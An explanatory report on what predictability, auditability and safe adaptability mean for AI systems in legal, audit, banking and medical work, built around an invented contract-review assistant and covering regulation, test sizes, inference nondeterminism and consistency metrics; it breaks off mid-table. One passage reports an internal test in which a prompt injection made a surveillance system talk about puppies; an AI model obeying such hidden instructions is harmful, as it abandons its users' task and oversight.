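# Predictability, auditability and safe adaptability of AI systems in professional work

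## What the three requirements mean in professional work

People look for predictability, auditability and safe adaptability in an AI system before they let it do part of a lawyer's, doctor's, accountant's or banker's work. A predictable system treats like cases alike, and people can tell in advance where it is likely to go wrong. An auditable system leaves evidence good enough for someone else to review. A safely adaptable system can improve or take an update without getting worse at what it already did well.

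Developers usually measure the share of test cases a system gets right, but professionals are responsible for each individual case. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) holds solicitors in England and Wales accountable for all the work they deliver, whether or not they used AI to prepare it, and holds supervisors accountable for the work they delegate. Similarly, guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors in Britain, leaves full responsibility for audit quality with the firm and the partner in charge of the engagement.

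Clients also expect to be treated like similar clients. *Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors, describes a longtime customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same application file to two of its offices, received two very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that when researchers gave identical cases to an insurer's staff, underwriters differed by a median of 55% and claims adjusters by 43%, while executives had expected about 10%. A buyer who demands perfect uniformity from a machine is therefore asking for something human staff don't deliver. It is still reasonable to ask for more consistency than staff provide, because a firm can run one case through a machine fifty times in an afternoon and measure how much the results vary.

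The SRA's code of conduct requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, and a client may challenge advice years after the firm gave it. By then the lawyer may have left and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

Suppose two systems each get 90 out of 100 contracts right. If the first fails only on contracts under foreign law, the firm can send those to a lawyer and rely on the rest. If the second could fail on any contract, a lawyer has to check all 100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools. It argues that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable as a system that acts unattended.

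### The parts of a system

In the invented example used below, a law firm has an assistant that reads confidentiality agreements, contracts in which one party promises to keep another's information secret. For each agreement, the assistant answers the same list of questions: how long the duty of secrecy lasts, which country's law governs, and whether the client must return or destroy documents at the end. It then drafts a short note, which a lawyer reads, corrects if necessary and signs off.

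The system is built around a language model, a program that generates text one word or word-fragment at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next word from the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The software may not always pick the most likely word. For example, the answer to the question about duration might depend on a single word, with the model giving "five" a probability of 0.9 and "two" a probability of 0.1. A run is one complete attempt by the system at one case. If the software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, the chance that ten runs all produce "five" is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the software favour the most likely word more strongly, but even at a temperature of zero, runs can differ for reasons such as server load.

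The system consists of the model, the prompt (the standing instructions, including the list of questions), tools such as the program that turns a scanned contract into text, reference documents such as the firm's playbook of acceptable terms, a memory of earlier cases and corrections, and the settings. A change to any of these can change the system's behaviour. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) counts badly written prompts and incomplete source documents, as well as faults in the model, as causes of deficient output. Stored cases can also affect the output when the model stays the same. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), four of seven models followed the recorded outcomes of similar past cases they were given.

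A conventional payroll program returns the same wage for the same hours and rate, and if it doesn't, somebody reports a bug. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the older methods of safety assurance, in fields like aviation and nuclear power, to this regularity. Engineers write a precise specification, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and an approval largely holds until the next design change. Little of this applies to a language model. Developers train it to predict the next word, not to meet a specification, and find out afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour varies with the prompt, and the supplier may update it without notice.

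People who build software for a living still want it to behave predictably. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026. They included software architects and engineering leads from telecoms, defence, cars, aviation, energy, banking, insurance and government, but no lawyers or doctors. They largely agreed that a trustworthy system does its job, does it consistently and does nothing else. An architect of defence surveillance systems warned that people will stop using a system if they make the same request twice and get two completely different results. He also didn't want the system to do anything extra, such as connect to "some secret server somewhere". An engineering lead at a retail bank described a trustworthy process as one that runs to plan, stands up to an audit and leaves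 a trail that people can follow.

The interviewees knew that generative AI does not readily behave this way. A development lead in airline crew planning described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong. The defence architect could accept changes of wording as long as the facts were present and correct. This partly solves the problem, and it suits the law firm too. The assistant may phrase its note differently every morning, as long as it doesn't report five years on Monday and two on Tuesday. The researchers interviewed eighteen people, picked for variety, so the study cannot show how common these views are. Many of the interviewees also had in mind AI that writes software, not AI that reads contracts.

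### Predictability

Predictability covers two properties: the system treats like cases alike, and people can tell in advance which cases it is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call the first "consistency", measured over repeated runs, and reserve "predictability" for the second. The distinction matters in practice because, across the 15 models they measured, stated confidence matched actual success noticeably better in recent releases, while consistency of outcome remained low.

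At the firm, the assistant could have either property without the other. It might give the same governing law for each agreement on every run, but get five in a hundred wrong and present those five with the same assurance as the rest. Or its answers on badly scanned agreements might change from run to run, while every lawyer at the firm knows that the scans are the cause. The second problem is easier to manage because the firm can send bad scans to a person, whereas nothing marks the five wrong answers for review.

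Deciding which cases are "alike" takes professional judgement. Two agreements that differ only in the client's name should get the same answers, but a difference in governing law may justify different ones. The FRC's guidance, which describes language models as "inherently probabilistic", lists inconsistency with earlier outputs among their five kinds of defect only where the inconsistency has no justification.

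### Auditability

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for a reviewer to establish what it did, whether it complied with the rules, and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) poses these questions and divides auditability into five measurable dimensions. It also distinguishes accountability, which is the goal, from auditability, the system property that makes the goal reachable, and auditing, the work of reconstructing events from the evidence.

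Suppose someone sues the firm's client in 2031 for breaking a duty of secrecy, and the client asks why the firm's note said the duty would last two years. A reviewer will need the agreement as the assistant received it, the model version and the playbook in force that day, the assistant's answers, any corrections to them, the name of the lawyer who approved the note, and some assurance that nobody has edited the file since.

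An explanation from the assistant cannot replace that file. The assistant can write a fluent paragraph on why the answer is two years, but that paragraph is also generated text and does not establish which version of the playbook was in use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines explainability as making a system's workings understandable to people, and auditability as whether a system can be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not it is explainable. Explanations do help an auditor, as the paper adds, but the firm could defend its 2031 file without anyone understanding the arithmetic inside the model, much as it could defend a lawyer's file without knowing how the lawyer's brain works.

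Live monitoring often uses the same data as an audit but serves a different purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability by whether authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, and treats monitoring and alerts as one use of the audit data, for responding to incidents. An alert that the assistant has stopped reading scanned pages helps staff respond that day, but a reviewer in 2031 can't use it if the firm deletes its dashboard data after thirty days. Even permanently stored dashboard data may be insufficient. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names but omit approvals, which a reviewer needs to determine who was responsible. Firms also need records when software blocks forbidden actions, because somebody may later have to account for the actions it allowed.

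The scheme covers only rules that a machine can check, such as whether a lawyer approved the note before it went out. Another lawyer would still have to judge whether the note was sensible advice for that client.

### Safe adaptability

Safe adaptability is the ability to improve or be updated while behaviour that was already acceptable stays acceptable. A better average does not establish it. If the old version handled 90 agreements in 100 correctly and the new one handles 94, the new version may have corrected seven errors and introduced three, which would leave the clients behind those three agreements worse off.

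A system changes either through planned updates or through learning during use. In a planned update, somebody decides to alter a part, such as the model or the playbook, tests the result and picks a release date. Learning during use changes the system as a by-product of the work. For example, a lawyer corrects an answer, the assistant stores the correction, and the next agreement comes out differently although nobody decided that it should. If the correction reflected one client's unusual preference, the assistant may then apply it to every client.

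A supplier's update fits neither description neatly, because the supplier planned it but the firm may learn of it only when answers start to shift. The FRC's guidance therefore recommends that audit firms monitor updates to every component, including third-party components, and control whether and how those updates reach the system. The definition of trustworthiness that Bosch and colleagues drew from their interviews does not cover change. This looks like a gap, because some interviewees were already struggling with it. One architect of driver-assistance systems now plans how to collect safety evidence across the next four or five software releases, rather than verifying a single release as is usual.

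### Where the requirements come apart and collide

Each requirement can fail while the others hold. If the firm keeps only the final note, auditability fails even when the assistant's answers are steady, its weak spots are known and its updates are carefully tested, because nobody in 2031 can establish which playbook applied. Safe adaptability fails if adding a question to the list changes the answers to the old questions, even if the firm has complete records. Predictability fails if the same agreement yields five years on one run and two on the next, even if the records are complete and every update leaves success rates as high as before on every type of agreement.

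A system can be predictable, auditable and safely adaptable and still be wrong. *‘Noise’ is Costing Wall Street Billions* (The Acquirer's Multiple, 2016) reprints a passage in which Kahneman and his colleagues describe a bathroom scale that always reads four pounds light. The scale is free of noise but seriously biased. An owner who knows about the error can add the four pounds back. The problem is worse when the standard used to check the system contains the same error. Suppose the firm's playbook misstates the law on how long secrecy duties last, and the lawyers who wrote the firm's test answers relied on the playbook. The assistant then gives every client the same wrong advice. The firm's forecasts of where the assistant will fail still look accurate when measured against those test answers, the files are complete, and every update preserves the behaviour.

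Some language models have given consistent but incorrect answers in experiments with legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how language models judge the ordinary meaning of legal language, found that some behaved "like stopped clocks", giving the same judgment for most inputs regardless of the scenario. Most of the models had received little training beyond the initial pass over a large body of text, so the result is a poor guide to the products a firm would buy today. But the models that repeated the same judgment would have scored well on a test that measured only consistency.

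The requirements also conflict with one another. If a firm freezes every part of the assistant, the assistant becomes easier to predict but keeps its errors. The mistake in the playbook persists until someone unfreezes the system, and a new court ruling can make a correct answer wrong even if the system hasn't changed. Once the firm corrects the mistake, this month's client gets a different answer on the same clause than last month's client did. The firm should want this unequal treatment, but it should be able to show when the change took effect and why.

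An AI system that learns is harder to audit. If the assistant's memory grows with every correction, the system that read an agreement on Tuesday may have changed by Friday, and a reviewer who reruns the case then is testing a different system. The FRC's 2025 guidance, *AI in Audit*, gives the ability of AI models to learn autonomously as one reason why clear documentation matters more for them. A firm that wants both learning and auditability has to save a dated copy of each state of the system, including its memory, and record in every case file which copy applied. The firm can also restore an earlier copy if the learning goes wrong. Bosch and colleagues report that an internal test at the defence architect's organisation used a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the system's input, and the surveillance system began to talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy the architect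 could offer was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

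## Setting the standard for a particular job

A wrong answer in the assistant's draft wastes a few minutes if a lawyer reads the draft, but it can lead to a lawsuit for the client if the assistant approves the agreement by itself. The firm therefore needs a separate standard for each job it gives the system. To write one, it lists the decisions the system makes, states the harm of each kind of error, and establishes whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. It then finds the rules that apply and sets thresholds it can test.

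### Decisions and errors

The list of decisions tends to be longer than the product's description suggests. The assistant "reads agreements", but it also decides whether a scanned page is legible, which clause answers each question, whether two clauses conflict and what to leave out of the note. A firm that tests only the answers won't notice that the assistant has skipped an illegible page.

Some errors on the same question do much more harm than others. If an agreement imposes five years of secrecy and the assistant reports two, the client may disclose the information in year three and end up in court. If the agreement says two years and the assistant reports five, the client keeps quiet for longer than necessary. An accuracy score counts both errors equally. The firm should therefore define a serious error in writing, for instance as a wrong or missing answer that could lead the client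 to break the agreement or sign terms it would have refused. It can set a separate, looser limit for minor errors such as a misspelt company name.

### Assisting a professional and acting unattended

The firm is considering three uses. In the first, the assistant drafts the note and a lawyer reads the note and the whole agreement. In the second, it sorts incoming agreements into urgent ones, which a lawyer reads the same day, and routine ones, which wait up to a week. In the third, it approves agreements for signature and no lawyer sees them.

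The model could be identical in all three. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, advises its examiners to look past the technology. Its November framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI, suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much power to act the bank has given it. By these criteria, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

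The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a "human in the loop" as someone who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, and a "human on the loop" as someone who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The drafting lawyer is in the loop. A lawyer who watches a dashboard of unattended approvals is on the loop, and can stop the next approval but can't take back an agreement that the client has signed. The summary lists reversibility among the factors a bank may weigh, and it matters a great deal for unattended approvals. Sorting falls between drafting and unattended approval. Nobody checks the label before it takes effect, but a lawyer reads every agreement within a week, so a wrong label delays the work but doesn't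 keep the agreement from being read.

### Rules for banks

From 2011 US banks worked under SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a model's output leads to a bad decision. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to determine the controls for those systems through their own risk management. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

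The agencies planned to ask the industry about the gap through a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's notice of the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said they planned to issue it "in the near future". The request was still only a plan on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, since it applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. But it guides examiners and, as Morrison Foerster point out, creates no requirements for banks. The agencies have also proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside suppliers, which would affect systems a bank buys. They extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*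 (2026).

A bank that relies on the footnote alone may miss rules that apply to the decision itself. *Bank AI Audits*, from the trade site Regulatory Council, gives the example of a purchased assistant that helps analysts sort credit applications. The bank may record the assistant as outside the model-risk guidance, but if the assistant's output influences who gets a loan, Regulation B still requires the bank to give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons. The bank can't use a reason from a standard list unless it reflects the actual basis for the refusal.

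### The European Union's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, including keeping logs, on uses it classes as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

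Annex III lists several professional uses as high-risk. A bank's system for scoring individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but one for detecting financial fraud is not. The list also includes systems that set prices or assess risk for individuals' life and health insurance, screen job applicants, or triage emergency patients. In law, it covers systems that help a court, or someone acting for it, to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar use in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution. Diagnostic software usually qualifies as high-risk by the other route, as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

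The list leaves out a law firm's review of contracts for its clients, the audit of company accounts, bookkeeping, and credit scoring of companies. Even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk, and doesn't profile people.

The firm's assistant is therefore not high-risk in any of its three uses, even when it approves agreements unattended. It might well be high-risk if an arbitrator used it to interpret a disputed agreement. The Act classifies systems mainly by field of work, and the OCC by consequences and autonomy. A firm that relied on the Act alone would conclude that all three uses needed the same level of care, though some are more dangerous than others.

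### Professional duties

The professions' own rules apply regardless of the AI Act. For American lawyers the main document is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can and cannot do, and managing lawyers should set clear policies on its use and supervise and train staff. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In an example close to the firm's, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not necessarily read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. In England and Wales, the SRA's warning notice holds the solicitor accountable either way.

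Medical regulators leave less room for checking only a sample of an AI system's output. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. Under this policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and breaches a professional duty by failing to apply human judgement to its output. It is hard to see how a doctor could meet these requirements while a system acts unattended.

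ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing audit quality, makes the partner in charge responsible for directing and supervising the team, reviewing its work, and determining that it has the competence the job needs. The standard also warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's output even when other information casts doubt on it. In Britain, the FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI does not change the partner's responsibilities.

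These documents settle who answers for an error, but none gives an acceptable error rate. The firm has to choose one.

### Writing the thresholds

Suppose the firm handles 2,000 agreements a year, and its partners decide that no more than 1% of notes, or 20 a year, may reach clients with a serious error. If the lawyers who read the assistant's drafts catch four out of five serious errors, the firm can meet this target even if 5% of the drafts contain one. But the firm has to measure this catch rate, for example by planting known errors in drafts. It should also repeat the measurement, because a lawyer who hasn't found a mistake in months may start to skim.

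Sorting needs two thresholds. Overlooking an urgent agreement could make the client miss a deadline, so the firm might allow this for at most 1% of urgent agreements. Marking a routine agreement as urgent only brings a lawyer's work forward, so the firm could tolerate it for 20% of routine ones. The firm needs the second threshold because an assistant that labelled every agreement urgent would meet the first without sorting anything.

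For unattended approval, the serious error is approving an agreement that a competent lawyer would have refused. Nobody checks the assistant's work to catch four errors in five, so all its errors reach the client. At an error rate of 1%, the firm would expect 20 bad approvals if the assistant approved all 2,000 agreements. It might insist on 0.1%, which would mean two. It can tolerate a higher rate of needless refusals, because those agreements just go to a lawyer.

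| Use | Who checks before the output takes effect | Serious error | Threshold | Cases needed if the test finds no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A lawyer reads every note and agreement | Seriously wrong draft | Below 5% of drafts | 59 drafts |
| Sorting | Nobody, but a lawyer reads every agreement within a week | Urgent agreement marked routine | Below 1% of urgent agreements | 299 urgent agreements |
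| Unattended approval | Nobody | Approval a lawyer would have refused | Below 0.1% of approvals | 2,995 approvals |

### How many cases a test needs

The last column assumes the firm wants 95% confidence, which means that a system whose true error rate is at or above the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

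If the true error rate is 1%, the probability that the assistant handles *n* independent cases without error is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 0.05 at 299 cases. For a plan that tolerates one error, the firm adds the probability of exactly one error, which is *n* × 0.01 × 0.99 to the power (*n* − 1). The total first drops below 0.05 at 473 cases. A plan that tolerates two errors requires 628 cases. For a plan that tolerates no errors, the firm can estimate the number of cases by dividing three by the threshold error rate, which here gives 3 / 0.01 = 300.

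The firm must choose its plan before it sees any results. Suppose it tests 299 agreements, finds one error and only then decides to continue to 473. A system with a true error rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Good systems can fail these tests too. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has about a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is about 74%. A buyer who wants a good system to pass needs a larger test that allows a few errors.

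Testing the same agreements repeatedly shows whether the assistant gives consistent answers, but it provides almost no evidence about how the assistant handles other agreements. Suppose 3% of the firm's agreements contain an unusual clause that the assistant always misreads. If the firm picks 30 agreements at random and tests each one ten times, there is a 40% chance that none of them contains the clause. The firm would then see 300 perfect runs from a system with three times the permitted error rate. If it tested 300 different agreements picked at random, the chance of missing the clause would be about one in 9,000.

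Results from different documents may not be independent either. If 200 of the test agreements came from one company's template, the assistant's success on the first makes success on the other 199 likely. Answers within an agreement are also linked, because one bad scan can spoil all of them. The firm should therefore count agreements, not answers, and choose the agreements at random from the work it expects to give the assistant.

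The system may also do worse on one type of agreement than the result for the whole workload suggests. If 5% of agreements are under foreign law, a random sample of 299 will contain about 15 of them. If all 15 are free of errors, the firm can conclude only that the error rate for foreign-law agreements is below about 18%. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs to test 299 foreign-law agreements. Likewise, if one agreement in ten is urgent, the firm must go through roughly 2,990 agreements, about a year and a half of its work, to find 299 urgent ones for the sorting test.

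Testing an assistant for unattended approval takes a lot of lawyers' time. If a lawyer needs half an hour to establish the right answer for each agreement, 2,995 agreements take about 1,500 hours. The lawyers' answers also have to be more reliable than the assistant's, because a test cannot confirm an error rate of 0.1% if the people marking it are wrong 1% of the time. A firm that can't afford such a test could let the assistant approve only one narrow type of agreement, such as those on the client's own unaltered form, or have a lawyer check the assistant's decisions.

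### Fixed numbers or professional judgement

Regulators could spare firms this work by publishing the numbers themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI on their own, especially about agentic AI. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure is less alarming than it looks, since few people used generative AI in 2021, but a bank in court would surely like to show that it had met a standard. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that some state officials also want firmer rules, with state attorneys general asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal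 agencies.

A fixed threshold also makes it harder for a firm to relax its standard unnoticed. Once a firm has paid for a system and announced it, a 2% error rate can start to look acceptable to people who would have rejected it a year earlier. If the firm wrote down a limit of 1% in advance, somebody has to change the number openly, and a reviewer can ask why.

Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the agencies. It argues that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework, and that existing expectations on risk management still apply. SR 26-2 also notes that practices which work for one bank may be wrong for another with different risks. The same is true of the firm's three uses, since an official limit of 1% would be needlessly strict for drafts and too lax for unattended approvals. Official numbers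 also give suppliers a reason to choose easy test cases. An error that would ruin a client if it happened once may be too rare for any affordable test to find.

Graded standards fall between the two. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. Tiers allow stricter requirements for riskier systems, rather than a single error rate for all of them.

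A firm should set its own numerical thresholds, even though the case against a universal number is convincing. It should use its judgement to choose each threshold before the test, and record its reasons. SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force a change. This is useful even for systems outside its scope. At the law firm, the challenge could come from a partner who neither chose the assistant nor gains from its success, and who can refuse to let it approve agreements unattended after a test of only 59.

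## Testing whether the same case gets the same answer

The tests described so far measure how often the assistant makes mistakes across many different agreements. To find out whether it treats like cases alike, the firm has to run the same agreement through it several times and compare the answers. If they differ, the remedy depends on the cause.

### Why identical requests get different answers

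The most familiar cause of differing answers is the random choice of words. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that even a system that picks words at random will therefore repeat itself exactly if the model, input text, settings, seed and arithmetic all stay the same. A firm that rents a model through a supplier's service controls only some of these.

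If two runs on the same case differ by one word, everything after that word can differ too, including the answer. Suppose the assistant searches a long agreement before it writes a note. In one run it searches for "term" and finds the clause on how long the contract lasts. In the next it searches for "survival" and finds the clause that extends the duty of secrecy for three years after the contract ends, so the two notes give different answers.

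Rounding is a less obvious cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers for every word that small differences still arise.

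The order of addition changes because of how servers group requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. The law firm's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. The same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result however often a chip repeats it, so the lab, an AI company, rejects many engineers' earlier explanation that language models' answers vary because of chance differences in which core finishes first.

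Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, since the software then always picks the most likely word, but rounding differences remain. They can change which word is picked when two are nearly tied. If the model gives "five" a probability of 0.4501 and "two" a probability of 0.4499 in a quiet hour, a rounding difference in a busy hour can put "two" ahead. Customers also can't always set the temperature to zero. Rabanser and colleagues had to keep the suppliers' default settings for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

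The model may also receive different input even when the lawyer's request is the same, for instance because the playbook or the assistant's memory has changed since the last run. A tool may time out, causing the assistant to take different steps. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed doesn't prevent a web page or a database from changing.

Finally, an unannounced update by the supplier can change the answers even if the model stays the same, because new chips or software may add numbers in a different order. Version pinning, which a later section covers, prevents changes to the model but not to the supplier's servers.

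The firm can narrow down why the answers differ by saving the exact text that reached the model and sending it again several times. If the answers still differ, the cause is the server or the way the model picks words. If they agree but fresh runs from the original agreement don't, the firm should look at the search, the memory and the tools.

### Making the computation reproducible

*The Unseen Variable* summarizes work that Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The lab sent an openly available Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers in the model, so that the order of addition stayed the same at every batch size. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical.

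The 80 answers differed in wording, but not necessarily in meaning. The experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often a law firm should expect answers to vary. But it does show that the variation at temperature zero, which people had attributed to the nature of language models, came from a reversible engineering choice.

Making output reproducible slows the server. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports a 61.5% slowdown with the lab's version of the method. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34.35% when it built the method into SGLang, an open-source server program. *CoRun* (2026) reports that under other conditions such methods can more than double response times and cut the text a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one customer in a batch needs reproducible output, the whole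 batch has to use the slower method. In its test, this cut the server's output by 56%.

Both papers propose more efficient methods. CoRun keeps the fast arithmetic but pads every batch to the same size, so the order of addition never changes. It produced 15% to 324% more output per second than the lab's type of method. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, checks it with a fixed order of addition and redoes any part that differs. As *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains, the extra work is roughly proportional to the share of customers who ask for reproducible answers.

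A law firm that uses a supplier's hosted model can't install any of this. It has to find a supplier that offers reproducible output or run an open model on its own servers.

### Measuring consistency of outcome

Suppose the firm runs each test agreement five times and counts a run as a success if every answer is right. Let *p* be the share of an agreement's runs that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all cases. An agreement that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

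Two other measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. To estimate pass^3 from five recorded runs, the firm can list the ten possible sets of three runs and calculate the share in which all three succeeded. If four of the five runs succeeded, that share is four out of ten, so the estimate is 0.4.

| Agreement | Successful runs | *p* | (2*p* − 1)² | pass@3 | pass^3 |
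|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Average | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Pass@3 is useful if somebody can pick the right answer out of three, as a programmer can by running the code. The firm's clients each get one answer and need it to be right every time. A supplier that advertised pass@3 for these four agreements would be quoting twice the figure that matters to those clients.

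Agreement D scores as perfectly consistent because it fails every time. The other three agreements have an average outcome consistency of only 0.47. A system can therefore raise its score by failing more reliably, so the firm should always read outcome consistency alongside accuracy. Consistent correctness avoids this problem because it counts only the cases the system gets right every time. In these runs, that is one agreement in four, and the firm has not yet tested the same agreements presented in other ways.

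The formula also records only success or failure. If the assistant reported three years for agreement D on Monday, seven on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday, all wrong, D would still score 1. The firm should separately count how often the answers match.

Five runs also make a system look steadier than it is. A case with two equally likely results should score 0, but it will average 0.2 over five runs because chance often produces four or five matching results. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If the assistant gets an agreement wrong on one run in ten, five runs have only a 41% chance of showing the error, and the firm would need 29 runs for a 95% chance. The firm should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, since server load is one of the causes it is testing for.

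### Consistency of steps and of cost

Two runs can reach the same answer by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs using two scores. The first is based on how often each type of action occurs, and equals 1 if the mix is identical. The second is based on the order of the actions. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divide by the length of the longer list and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the assistant opens the agreement, reads it, consults the playbook and writes the note, but on another run consults the playbook before reading the agreement. The mix is the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one list of four actions into the other takes two substitutions, so the second score is 0.5.

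For resource use, they divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as time or money, by its mean, average these ratios and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1. If an agreement costs 10 pence on average with a standard deviation of 5 pence, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is *e* to the power −0.5, or about 0.61.

A firm may not want high scores on all of these measures. An assistant that suggests negotiating arguments is more useful if it produces different ones each time, and an agent that can try several routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. A fixed order of steps makes the assistant's work easier to review, but the firm doesn't need every step to match across runs. If the rules require the assistant to consult the playbook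 before it answers, the firm should test for that step directly and let the other steps vary.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested each model on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

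The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. They also had a language model write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record of its actions for broken rules.

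Their consistency figures should come only from the final version, because the first preprint used a faulty formula. It overestimated the spread between runs so much that every task with a mixed result scored zero. Agreement B, with four successes in five, would have scored zero, the same as an agreement with evenly split results, and the four agreements together would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.60. The team corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the error, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the revised overall scores. All the measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

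| Measure | Lowest of the 15 | Highest of the 15 |
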